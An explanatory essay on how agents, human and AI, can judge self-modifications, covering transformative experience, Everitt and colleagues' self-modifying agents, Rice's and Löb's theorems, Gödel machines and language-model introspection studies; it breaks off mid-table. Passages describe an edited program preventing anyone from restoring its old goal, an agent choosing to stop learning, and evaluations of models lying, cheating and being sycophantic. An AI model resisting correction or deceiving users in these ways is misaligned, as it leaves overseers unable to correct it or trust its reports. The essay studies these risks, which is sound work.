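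Testimony does seem enough for the box. An agent that wants to avoid harming itself has little reason to ignore good evidence because it came from someone else. But becoming a vampire may change your standards, which looking into the box does not. In Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience*, all your friends and family have become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically. You would hear the same recommendations whether vampire life were wonderful or the bite made people approve of whatever followed. Paul herself wonders whether Dracula's kiss twists a vampire's desires.

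People who have changed and then changed back are better witnesses. Patients who gambled while taking a Parkinson's drug and later stopped taking it can judge the gambling by something like their original standards, but they may not remember the other state well. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Bailey (2023) on whether a transformation can also make people lose their knowledge of what experiences were like before it. If it can, someone who has changed permanently may be no better at judging her old life than she once was at judging the new one.

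Statistics from many witnesses can also mislead someone who belongs to an exceptional group, as the philosopher Sarah Moss illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't rely on the figure of one half. Someone planning a self-change may belong to such a group without knowing it exists.

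### Giving the later self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice that may change her values, such as whether to adopt a child, should treat herself as a group of selves with different values and decide on behalf of the group.

As Randell explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (2023), Pettigrew first treats ignorance about one's future values as ordinary uncertainty. The chooser lists the values she might come to have and uses testimony or statistics to estimate how likely each is. She then combines the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted sum:

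$$U(o) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

Here $u_i(o)$ is the utility that self $i$ gives to outcome $o$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that self's opinion.

Suppose the jealous woman rates her life at 6 out of 10, and would keep rating it at 6 without the pill. Her present self rates life after the pill at 4, but she expects that her later self would rate it at 9. If the later self has weight $w$ and the present self has the rest, the pill is worth

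$$4(1-w) + 9w = 4 + 5w$$

This is more than 6 if $w$ is greater than 0.4. If the later self has only an 80 per cent chance of rating life at 9, and otherwise rates it at 2, her expected rating is 7.6, and $w$ must exceed about 0.56.

The method shows where the disagreement lies, but its verdict depends on the weights. Suppose a worse pill would ruin its taker's life while making her rate that life at 10. Her present self rates it at 0, so the pill is worth $10w$ and beats staying as she is when $w$ is above 0.6. The later self could easily get that much weight if each future year counts as much as the present one. Pettigrew's formula doesn't require such weights, and she could give less to a self whose approval the pill produced. But the formula doesn't supply the way she would then need to tell corrupted approval from a real improvement in judgement.

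Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, when the problem was how to choose for a future self as *oneself*. She also doubts that two selves' ratings can be compared, since a 9 from one may not mean the same as a 9 from the other. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match their scales, but whether any such comparison succeeds is still an open question.

Randell objects to how Pettigrew obtains the numbers for each self. Pettigrew uses the gambles that a person would accept. Suppose the best outcome scores 10 and the worst 0. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best and a 25 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome scores 7.5. Randell argues that for some transformative experiences, such as climbing a dangerous mountain, the risk is part of the value, so this method can't measure the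 value accurately. Self-modification may cause another problem. A drug that makes its taker bolder would change which gambles she accepts, and therefore her scores, even if she likes everything as much as before.

### Forgetting on purpose

The jealous woman could leave her feelings alone and instead try to believe that her husband is faithful, whatever the facts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, argues that nobody can choose such a belief rationally. To know whether it would serve her, she needs an accurate view of what would follow from believing it and from not believing it. She must then forget that view, and forget that she forgot it. If she skips the investigation, she is choosing without knowing whether the belief would serve her.

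Yudkowsky gives the example of a driver who feels happier because he overrates his own skill. He stops bothering with a seat belt, and one crash can do him more harm than all the worry he avoided. He can't weigh that risk against the comfort unless he knows how well he really drives. Yudkowsky adds that people about to act blindly check their memory for dangers, find none, and wrongly conclude that there are none.

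Part of this argument concerns a limit of human psychology, which is that people cannot make themselves believe something at will. A program might compare the consequences and then delete its record of the comparison, but it would still need the accurate view first.

The argument is also too strong as a general rule, because an agent can sometimes know how much harm ignorance will do without knowing the truth itself. A patient may reasonably decline a test for an untreatable disease if neither result would change what she does. The driver could make a firm habit of wearing his seat belt before he tries to become more confident. But his new belief would also affect his decisions about speeding, overtaking and driving when tired, and his precautions would cover only the decisions he had thought of.

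A false belief can mislead an agent whose values haven't changed. The woman who has talked herself into trusting her husband still wants him to be faithful, and she sincerely reports that he is. Judging a change afterwards therefore requires accurate information as well as the old standards.

### Three ways to score an edit

The choice between old and new standards also appears in the mathematics of self-modifying agents. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a chess program whose text interface has a bug. Instead of entering a move, the program can enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score.

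A hedonistic, an ignorant and a realistic agent would each value this edit differently. The hedonistic agent uses

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

Here $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function in force after the act, and $V$ scores each later step by the function in force at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both score later steps by their present function, but only the realistic agent accounts for how the edit will change its behavior.

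Suppose the program gets 1 for each win and 0 for any other result, and that it wins 60 per cent of its games. After the edit, every move looks equally good to it, and it wins only 10 per cent. Counting from the first game after the edit, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of $s$ in every game has a total value of

$$s + 0.9s + 0.9^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-0.9} = 10s$$

| Agent | Value of making no edit | Value of the edit | Choice |
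|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | No edit |

The edit is worth 1 by the original function. The hedonistic agent makes it because its later self will be perfectly satisfied, much as the jealous woman might take the pill because she expects to be glad. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected result is 3.5, although it could have had 6.

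Everitt and colleagues proved a safety theorem for realistic agents, but it covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A new policy may act badly in other situations. This shouldn't matter if the agent's edits do what it expects, but an edit that goes wrong may put the agent in a situation that the theorem doesn't cover.

An agent with an incomplete self-model fails the theorem's condition of knowing how its acts will modify it. To represent such an agent, let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that it *predicts* it will follow:

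$$Q = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\hat{\pi}}\right]$$

In Everitt and colleagues' terms, an agent that correctly predicts how a modification will change its policy is realistic, and one that predicts no change is ignorant. An agent that has overlooked a category of effects is in between. It foresees the changes it considered but assumes that the rest of its conduct will stay the same, so it is ignorant about the effects it overlooked.

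Suppose the chess program considers deleting a slow routine so that it can examine more positions. It predicts that it will win 65 per cent of its games after the edit, so it values the edit at 6.5. But the routine also recognised a common trap, and without it the program wins only 40 per cent, which is worth 4. The program judged the edit by its present goal and tried to predict how its play would change, but the edit still harmed it.

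The theorem also assumes that the agent already chooses optimally. Such an agent has little to gain from self-modification except doing the same things faster. A program that wins 60 per cent of its games and could do better has more reason to edit itself, but the theorem does not apply to it.

Sticking to present standards can also keep an agent from improving them. Everitt and colleagues point out that some designs let an agent's utility function change as it learns what to value. A realistic agent would judge those future changes by its current function, so it would want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It might also stop exploring because, by its current estimate, exploration usually lowers expected utility.

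### Keeping an unmodified copy

An agent that can't reliably predict what an edit will do might try it on a copy and let the unmodified version decide whether to keep the change. Programmers do something similar when they test new code on a separate branch before adding it to the main program.

Judging a change by the earlier standards catches large, quick losses in things that the old version values and can measure. Over 20 games, the original chess program would win about 12, while the copy that always scores itself 1 would win about 2. More games would also show that deleting the slow routine had made the program worse, even if the original had not foreseen this.

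Rare harms are harder to catch. If an edit causes one serious failure in every thousand conversations, a trial of 500 has about a 61 per cent chance ($0.999^{500}$) of containing none. The agent would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

More conversations won't reveal a harm that needs time to develop. Some patients taking dopamine drugs began gambling only after years of treatment, so a one-month trial could not have revealed the problem, however many patients took part. An agent can run the comparison for longer, but by then the edited version may have made promises and learned things that would be lost by going back to the earlier version. Slow harms can also build up over several edits if the agent compares each version only with the one just before it.

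Restoring an AI system from a saved copy undoes a change more completely than a person can. Paul notes that an experience may be effectively irreversible even when you can undo the action, because you can't wipe away what the experience did to you. A restored program has no trace of the experience, unless someone transfers the edited version's memories to it. But restoring the program doesn't unsend the emails the edited version sent, and people have already acted on its output.

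The distractible agent could change back but no longer wanted to, and Yudkowsky warned of the same danger with emotions: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." The edited chess program in Everitt and colleagues' example would also stop others from changing it back, because its only remaining task is to prevent anyone from restoring its old utility function. So giving someone else the authority to reverse an edit is not enough if the successor can interfere with them.

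People can't make copies of themselves, but they can ask someone to hold them to their old standards. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing and side with his younger self.

Whether she should obey is less clear, since a young bigot could give his wife the same instruction. Yudkowsky asks why a past self's desire to go back should bind the present self at all. One answer is that the earlier self might never have agreed to the change without a guaranteed return. That argument seems strong for a week's trial but much weaker after twenty years, when the later self has a life of its own to lose.

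The unmodified copy is also a poor judge of gains it can't appreciate. Suppose an agent with no ear for music gives its successor one. The old version sees that the new one spends two hours a day listening to string quartets and finishes less work, so it votes to undo the change. It is in the same position as Paul's human deciding whether to become a vampire. If the old version has a veto, it will tend to block improvements in taste or moral understanding along with harmful changes.

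Accepting whatever the successor likes would be no better. Yudkowsky thinks we can't keep our exact human emotions forever, but expects random replacements to be bad on average, so we need criteria for telling good changes from bad. An agent could start by asking its successor for reasons and letting the old copy check them. The successor might show that it notices patterns in the quartets that the old copy can verify on paper, or that it has become better at hearing distress in people's voices, a skill the old copy already values.

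If the old copy still isn't persuaded, the agent could teach it more about music. But the more the copy comes to share the successor's interests, the less useful it is as an independent judge. If it never comes to share them, its vote to undo the change may show only that it can't appreciate music.

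## Is there a limit in principle to how well an agent can predict itself?

The failures so far came from a narrow search for effects or a faulty self-model, and an agent could improve both. But some kinds of self-prediction are impossible. Logicians and computer scientists have proved several such limits, each narrower than the claim that an agent can't know itself.

### An agent that defies its forecast

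Suppose a machine predicts whether an agent will press a button and shows the agent its forecast. If the agent always does the opposite of what was forecast, every forecast the machine shows is wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and it works even if the agent is simple and deterministic. An observer who hides the forecast from the agent can still be right every time. The problem arises only when the agent sees the forecast before it acts, which an agent predicting itself can't avoid.

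The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even if physics were deterministic, a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states. In one of his arguments, he alluded to Tristram Shandy, the fictional narrator who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it. A machine that records a full description of itself changes while recording it, so the description is always out of date. Popper also argued that giving the machine information about itself can change what it does next.

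The brain researcher Donald MacKay made a similar argument in 1960. Suppose your brain is as mechanical as a clock, and an observer has a perfect description of its next state. If you believe the description, your brain changes and the description no longer fits. The observer could adjust it to be correct if you believed it, but it would then be incorrect if you didn't, so you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay concluded that your choice may be fully determined even though you could reject any complete forecast of it without being wrong.

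The observer's adjustment also shows how a forecast can survive being read. Suppose an agent that reads a forecast $p$ of its chance of pressing the button then presses it with probability $0.9 - 0.5p$. The correct forecast satisfies

$$p = 0.9 - 0.5p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.6$$

If the machine announces 60 per cent, the agent presses 60 per cent of the time. An agent that presses whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and never otherwise, still makes every forecast wrong. But if it tosses a coin when the forecast is exactly 50 per cent, that forecast is correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a theoretical device that works this way, called a *reflective oracle*. It answers questions about programs that can consult it, and randomises its answers wherever a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

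An agent planning a self-modification usually wants its forecasts to be right, so it has no reason to defy them. The diagonal argument matters to such an agent mostly because of what computer scientists have proved with it.

### What no program can decide about every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can take the text of any other program and always say correctly whether it will finish or run forever. If such a program existed, a programmer could write another that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no program can check for such a property correctly in every case.

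*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that wants to accept only real improvements. In its simplest model, a program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The current agent $p$ scores 0. A checking program $V$ reads $p$ and a proposed replacement $q$, and must always either approve ($V = 1$) or reject ($V = 0$). Suppose $V$ approves every real improvement and nothing else. Someone can then write a $q$ that, on input 0, runs $V$ on $p$ and itself, and outputs $1 - V(p,q)$, the opposite of $V$'s verdict.

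If the checker approves $q$, $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement, and if the checker rejects $q$, $q$ scores 1 and would have been a real improvement, so no such checker exists. A checker that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could run it on every sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. Keeping the checker's code secret makes $q$ harder to write, but $q$ still exists.

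*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the same limit applies to whether a property survives a system's next self-modification. Asking a second AI to supervise doesn't remove the limit if that AI is equally general and also modifies itself.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about enhancing brains doubted his claim that a modular AI could make a billion upgrades with guarantees of correctness. The commenter thought the halting problem showed that an intelligent system can't know how it would react to everything. Yudkowsky answered that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for telling whether a computation outputs 5, but that we can still know that 2 + 3 = 5, and programmers can choose to work with code they understand.

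Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. An agent that considers only edits of a kind it can analyse never has to evaluate the troublesome $q$. Moser and colleagues also show that guarantees return if the checker evaluates only what each candidate does within a fixed number of steps, because it can run the candidate for that long. The troublesome $q$ would have to run the checker, which takes longer than the limit, so $q$ never produces an output in time.

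The commenter then raised a better objection, that someone might prove a new component works correctly and still not know whether the whole system would be better with it in an unpredictable environment. Rice's theorem doesn't settle this either way. Yudkowsky's answer also depends on somebody understanding the code, which is rarely the case for a trained network. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that even the engineers who design current systems often can't follow the systems' thinking, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning.

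### The cost of simulating oneself

An agent that can't analyse itself could still run a simulation of itself and watch. But it can't do this for the very decision it is making. Let $T$ be the total work that goes into the decision, and let $C$ be the part that isn't simulation. If the decision includes a complete simulation of the agent making that decision, then

$$T \geq C + T$$

which no finite $T$ can satisfy when $C$ is greater than zero. The simulated agent would also have to simulate itself, and so on without end. Levine describes programs that would face a similar regress because each simulates the other before acting. They escape it by acting without a simulation some small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the chain ends after an average of 20 runs, though the agent then sometimes acts without any forecast.

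An agent that predicts its later behaviour avoids the regress, but the prediction still takes a lot of computation. To find out everything its edited self would do next year, the agent has to do a year's worth of that self's thinking and guess what requests will arrive. A computer ten times as fast would finish the prediction in about five weeks, but the edited self could use the same computer to finish its year's work in five weeks too.

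Sometimes a shortcut gives a program's result in fewer steps. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time takes about $n$ steps, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer almost immediately. But if an agent has a shortcut that reproduces all of its own behaviour, it can use the shortcut to act, and simulating itself then takes as much computation as acting. So it has to rely on forecasts that leave out most of the detail.

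Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes such a forecast for an agent considering an increase in its own computing power. The agent can't use its present resources to compute everything it would compute with greater ones, and the world keeps changing while it tries. Hibbard suggests that the agent learn from its own history how its results depend on its resources. He cites Ferreira's finding that a chess program's rating depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. A programmer can therefore estimate how strong an improved version will be before building it.

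### Knowing that a successor will win

If a chess player could predict every move of a stronger program, she could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. She therefore can't predict exactly what the program will do from her own skill at chess, but she can be nearly certain that it will beat her.

Chess ratings make this kind of confidence precise. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

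$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Suppose a game-playing program gains 80 rating points for each extra move it searches ahead, and an edit lets it search five moves further. Its successor will be 400 points stronger and should score about 0.91 per game against the original. The program can calculate this without knowing any of the moves its successor will play.

An agent should be able to trust its future self to pursue its present goals intelligently without predicting exactly what that self will do. *Embedded Agency* calls this *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and compares it to planning a driving route through a new city without planning every step.

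The chess program's confidence depends on its successor still trying to win, and on the relation between search depth and rating continuing beyond the depths anyone has tested. The program has to learn both of these some other way. If the edit also reversed its goal, searching further ahead would make it better at losing. An agent making an unprecedented change has no such test results to extrapolate from.

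### A machine that edits itself only after a proof

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, so it might replace a track record. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a system that relies on proofs. It starts with any program for acting in the world and runs a second program alongside it that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, code, utility function and knowledge of its environment.

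The second program looks for a proof that rewriting some part of the machine's code now would produce more expected utility than leaving it alone and continuing to search. The machine makes the change only if the program finds such a proof. The comparison with further searching matters because a small improvement now may prevent a larger one later. The machine may even rewrite the program that searches for proofs, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains.

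In principle this deals with unlisted categories of effects, because the machine doesn't decide by adding up a list. Suppose the distractible agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function included its colleagues' feelings and whose axioms correctly described how it notices distress. If the harm to its colleagues outweighed the gain in speed, there would be no valid proof that the edit raised expected utility, even if the agent had never thought of that harm.

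But the machine rejects every change it can't prove to be good. Moser and colleagues show that, in their model, any such machine misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a replacement is better, the machine may have to prove that its present program will never finish, and no proof system can prove this in every case where it is true. Useful proofs are also hard to find when an agent learns from noisy experience. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proofs with statistical tests.

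### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A rewritten machine will go on to make its own proofs and act on them, so the original has to trust proofs that it hasn't seen. The logician Martin Löb proved a theorem in 1955 that stands in the way. Let $S$ be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, let $S \vdash \varphi$ mean that $S$ proves the sentence $\varphi$, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the sentence, within $S$, that $\varphi$ has a proof in $S$. Löb's theorem is then

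$$\text{if } S \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \vdash \varphi$$

$S$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it already proves. If $S$ proved this for every $\varphi$, it would prove every sentence, including "1 = 2". Levine points out that applying the theorem to a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

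The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then $\varphi$", so that $S$ proves

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$$

If $S$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, the statement that $S$ proves $\psi$, and $\varphi$ then follows. This argument can be formalized in $S$, so $S$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$. Suppose that $S$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Together these give $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $S$ proves $\psi$ and therefore $\Box\psi$, and $\varphi$ follows.

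Now take an agent that acts only when $S$ proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, it must show for every possible action $b$ that

$$\text{the successor does } b \;\Rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{safe}(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe}(b)$$

The design of the successor guarantees the first step. But by Löb's theorem, $S$ can prove the second only for actions that it already proves safe. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, which leaves little point in building a successor that finds them faster. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their paper, uses "tiling" for agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, in a repeating pattern.

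The agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system. Let $S_1$ be $S$ with an added axiom that whatever $S$ proves is true, let $S_2$ add the same axiom about $S_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $S_{10}$ can trust a successor that uses $S_9$. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and after ten rewrites the agent is using $S$ and can't approve another successor in this way.

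Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the effect either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most $k$ steps, which holds once $k$ is large enough. Levine says it is an open problem how much longer the proof of the conclusion may need to be than the proof of the premise.

An agent could trust its successors without a proof, but this leads to what *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's self will make sure this happens, so it needn't press it today, and as a result it never presses it.

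Löb's theorem can also help an agent predict a copy of itself. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Arithmetic can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. This prediction works because a FairBot acts in line with the proof it finds, unlike the button-presser, which acts against its forecast.

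However, the same reasoning can make an agent choose badly. An agent in *Embedded Agency* can take a $5 or a $10 note. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so gives it $5 and that taking the $10 would give it nothing. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If it had such a proof, it would take the $5, which would make "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. So the claim is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. An agent considering an improvement to itself could likewise prove that the edit is worthless just because it won't make the edit.

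### From proof to probability

Recent work avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring less of the agent. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They only need to expect a successor to do better than the alternatives, without proving that all of its actions are safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) outlines results in which agents that maximise expected utility keep their own properties over time. Abram Demski invited people to join this research in *Seeking Collaborators*. In a reply there, someone who appears to be Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because the probabilistic results seem strong enough.

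He also explains there why reflective oracles don't solve the problem of Vingean reflection. Agents that consult such an oracle can foresee the output of any computation, including their own. Trusting an agent is easy when you can foresee everything it will do, but real agents don't have that foresight.

These results depend on strong assumptions. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update* from January 2026, *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain, much as Everitt and colleagues did. A later paper, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking. This is closer to how a person chooses a drug, but the agent still has to estimate how likely a disruption is and how bad it would be. Estimating the value of a catch-all for unlisted effects is difficult for the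 same reason.

*Understanding Trust* also assumes that the agent knows what its future self will judge best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that if the error in that knowledge is never more than $\varepsilon$, no self-modification should look more than $\varepsilon$ better than keeping the present design. A small error therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. But the limit on the error must hold in every situation that a self-modification might lead to, including situations the agent hasn't thought of.

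### What the proof leaves out

Even a perfect proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down. Levine describes a hypothetical tool that gives a mathematician a correct proof of a weaker statement than she intended. The distractible agent could make the same mistake if it asked for a proof that its edited self will work at least 10 per cent faster and make no more typing mistakes. The proof could be flawless, but the edited agent would still ignore its grieving colleague, because the agent left effects of this kind out of the specification, just as it had left them off its list. The proof might also do harm if it persuaded the agent to stop looking for problems.

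Moser and colleagues give an example in which every update is provably an improvement by the stated measure and yet makes the program worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but so slowly that it misses the time limit on all of them. Each update makes it solve one of these tasks quickly and fail another completely.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved at all |
|---|---|---|
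| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A checker that counts the tasks solved within the time limit correctly approves every update, even though the program loses half its abilities. Occasional tests with a longer limit would expose the loss, but someone would first have to realise that slow solutions matter.

A Gödel machine could avoid such gaps if its utility function included everything the agent cares about. But people can't write down everything they care about. Although a language model's weights describe it exactly, nobody knows how to express "notices when someone is grieving" as a statement about those weights, so nobody can prove that an edit preserves that trait.

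Sometimes an agent can protect things that nobody has listed by proving that the edited program gives the same output as the old one for every input. This works for a faster sorting routine, but it rules out any edit meant to change behaviour. The distractible agent could instead seek a proof that it will respond as before to everything except pointless interruptions, but it would have to define those. If it defined them as "any message unrelated to the current task", its colleague's news would count as one, and the proof would still hold if the agent ignored her.

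## How well do people and language models know their own behaviour?

An agent that can't prove what an edit will do, and lacks the resources to simulate it, can still consult its self-model by asking itself how it behaves. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested how accurate the answers are in people and language models.

The tests cover three different abilities. The first is reporting a present inner state, such as "a noise has just broken my concentration". The second is predicting how one would behave now, such as how often one would stop work to comfort a colleague. The third is predicting how one would behave after a change to oneself. An agent planning to modify itself needs the third ability, but nearly all the evidence concerns the first two.

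An agent that accurately reports its present states and habits may still fail to predict its habits after it edits itself. A present state can cause the report of it, as a headache causes someone to say that her head hurts. A habit is harder to report this way because it consists of what the agent does across many situations, most of which aren't happening at the time. The edited agent's habits don't exist yet, so nothing inside the present agent can cause an accurate report of them. The agent has to infer them from its present habits and from what it knows about how the edit works.

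### Stockings, playing cards and headaches

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment presented as a consumer survey in a shop. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked about it directly.

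Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a theory about what usually makes someone like a thing, instead of observing what caused the choice. In other experiments they reviewed, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it.

Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it influenced. Some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway, so they may have been right to deny that position affected them. The shoppers were also explaining a choice, which is different from reporting a sensation. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own sensations, plans and focus of attention.

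In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that people make large and frequent mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they reflect on it carefully. For example, many people believe that they see most of what is in front of them clearly. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they are surprised by how near the centre it gets before they can identify it. He also doubted that people reliably know their own emotions, since a husband may sincerely deny anger that his wife can see.

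Tim Bayne and Maja Spener replied in *Introspective Humility* (2010) that introspection is more trustworthy on some questions than on others. Errors about the edges of vision don't show that people are wrong about whether they have a headache. Everyday skills support this reply. Someone focusing binoculars turns the wheel until the image looks sharp, and she could hardly succeed if she constantly misjudged how it looked. But introspection is less trustworthy on most of the questions that matter before a self-modification, such as what a person's irritability does for them.

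### Planting a concept in a language model

A language model that talks about its thoughts may just be imitating people who do so. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed to match.

Lindsey recorded an Anthropic model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, when it received the request "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. Then he told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. To succeed, the model had to report detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

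Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection had the best strength and location in the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with nothing injected, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The injections didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may succeed more often.

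In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, its responses stopped following the conversation. It also needed a good deal of prompting to report an injected concept. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

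Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question how to interpret the successes. In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only that something is odd gives the same answers as one that detects interference with its activations. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, so they established the objection only for the open-weight models.

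Other replications have also had mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that results in open models depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, though some ability remained after the controls. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, but such information helped a Qwen model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence that models can detect that something is wrong and then make up what it is, so noticing a concept and naming it may be separate abilities.

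Some models can therefore sometimes report on an internal state that they could not have inferred from their own output. This ability is narrow, and noticing an injected word one time in five does not show that a model knows how it treats upset colleagues.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Predicting one's own behaviour correctly doesn't require inner access, because a well-informed outsider may predict it just as well. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues therefore tested whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. They fine-tuned one model to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second word, and fine-tuned a second model on the same data to make the same predictions about the first. The first model's predictions were more accurate. They took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning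 that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

The outsider in such a test may do worse just because it is a different kind of model. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. These models had no special training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't refute Binder's experiment, but it suggests that similar models can substitute for each other.

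### Is the description about this model?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied this kind of control to behaviour that people worry about. They tested 12 model set-ups from six labs on nine evaluations, including ones for lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and demographic bias. Each evaluation has many conditions. The evaluation for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) uses school and university subjects as its conditions and measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

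The researchers then asked each model to predict its own rates. They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the measured ones and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted each model's behaviour.

| Information given | Model's forecast about itself | Its forecast about AI agents in general | Other models' forecasts about themselves |
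|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

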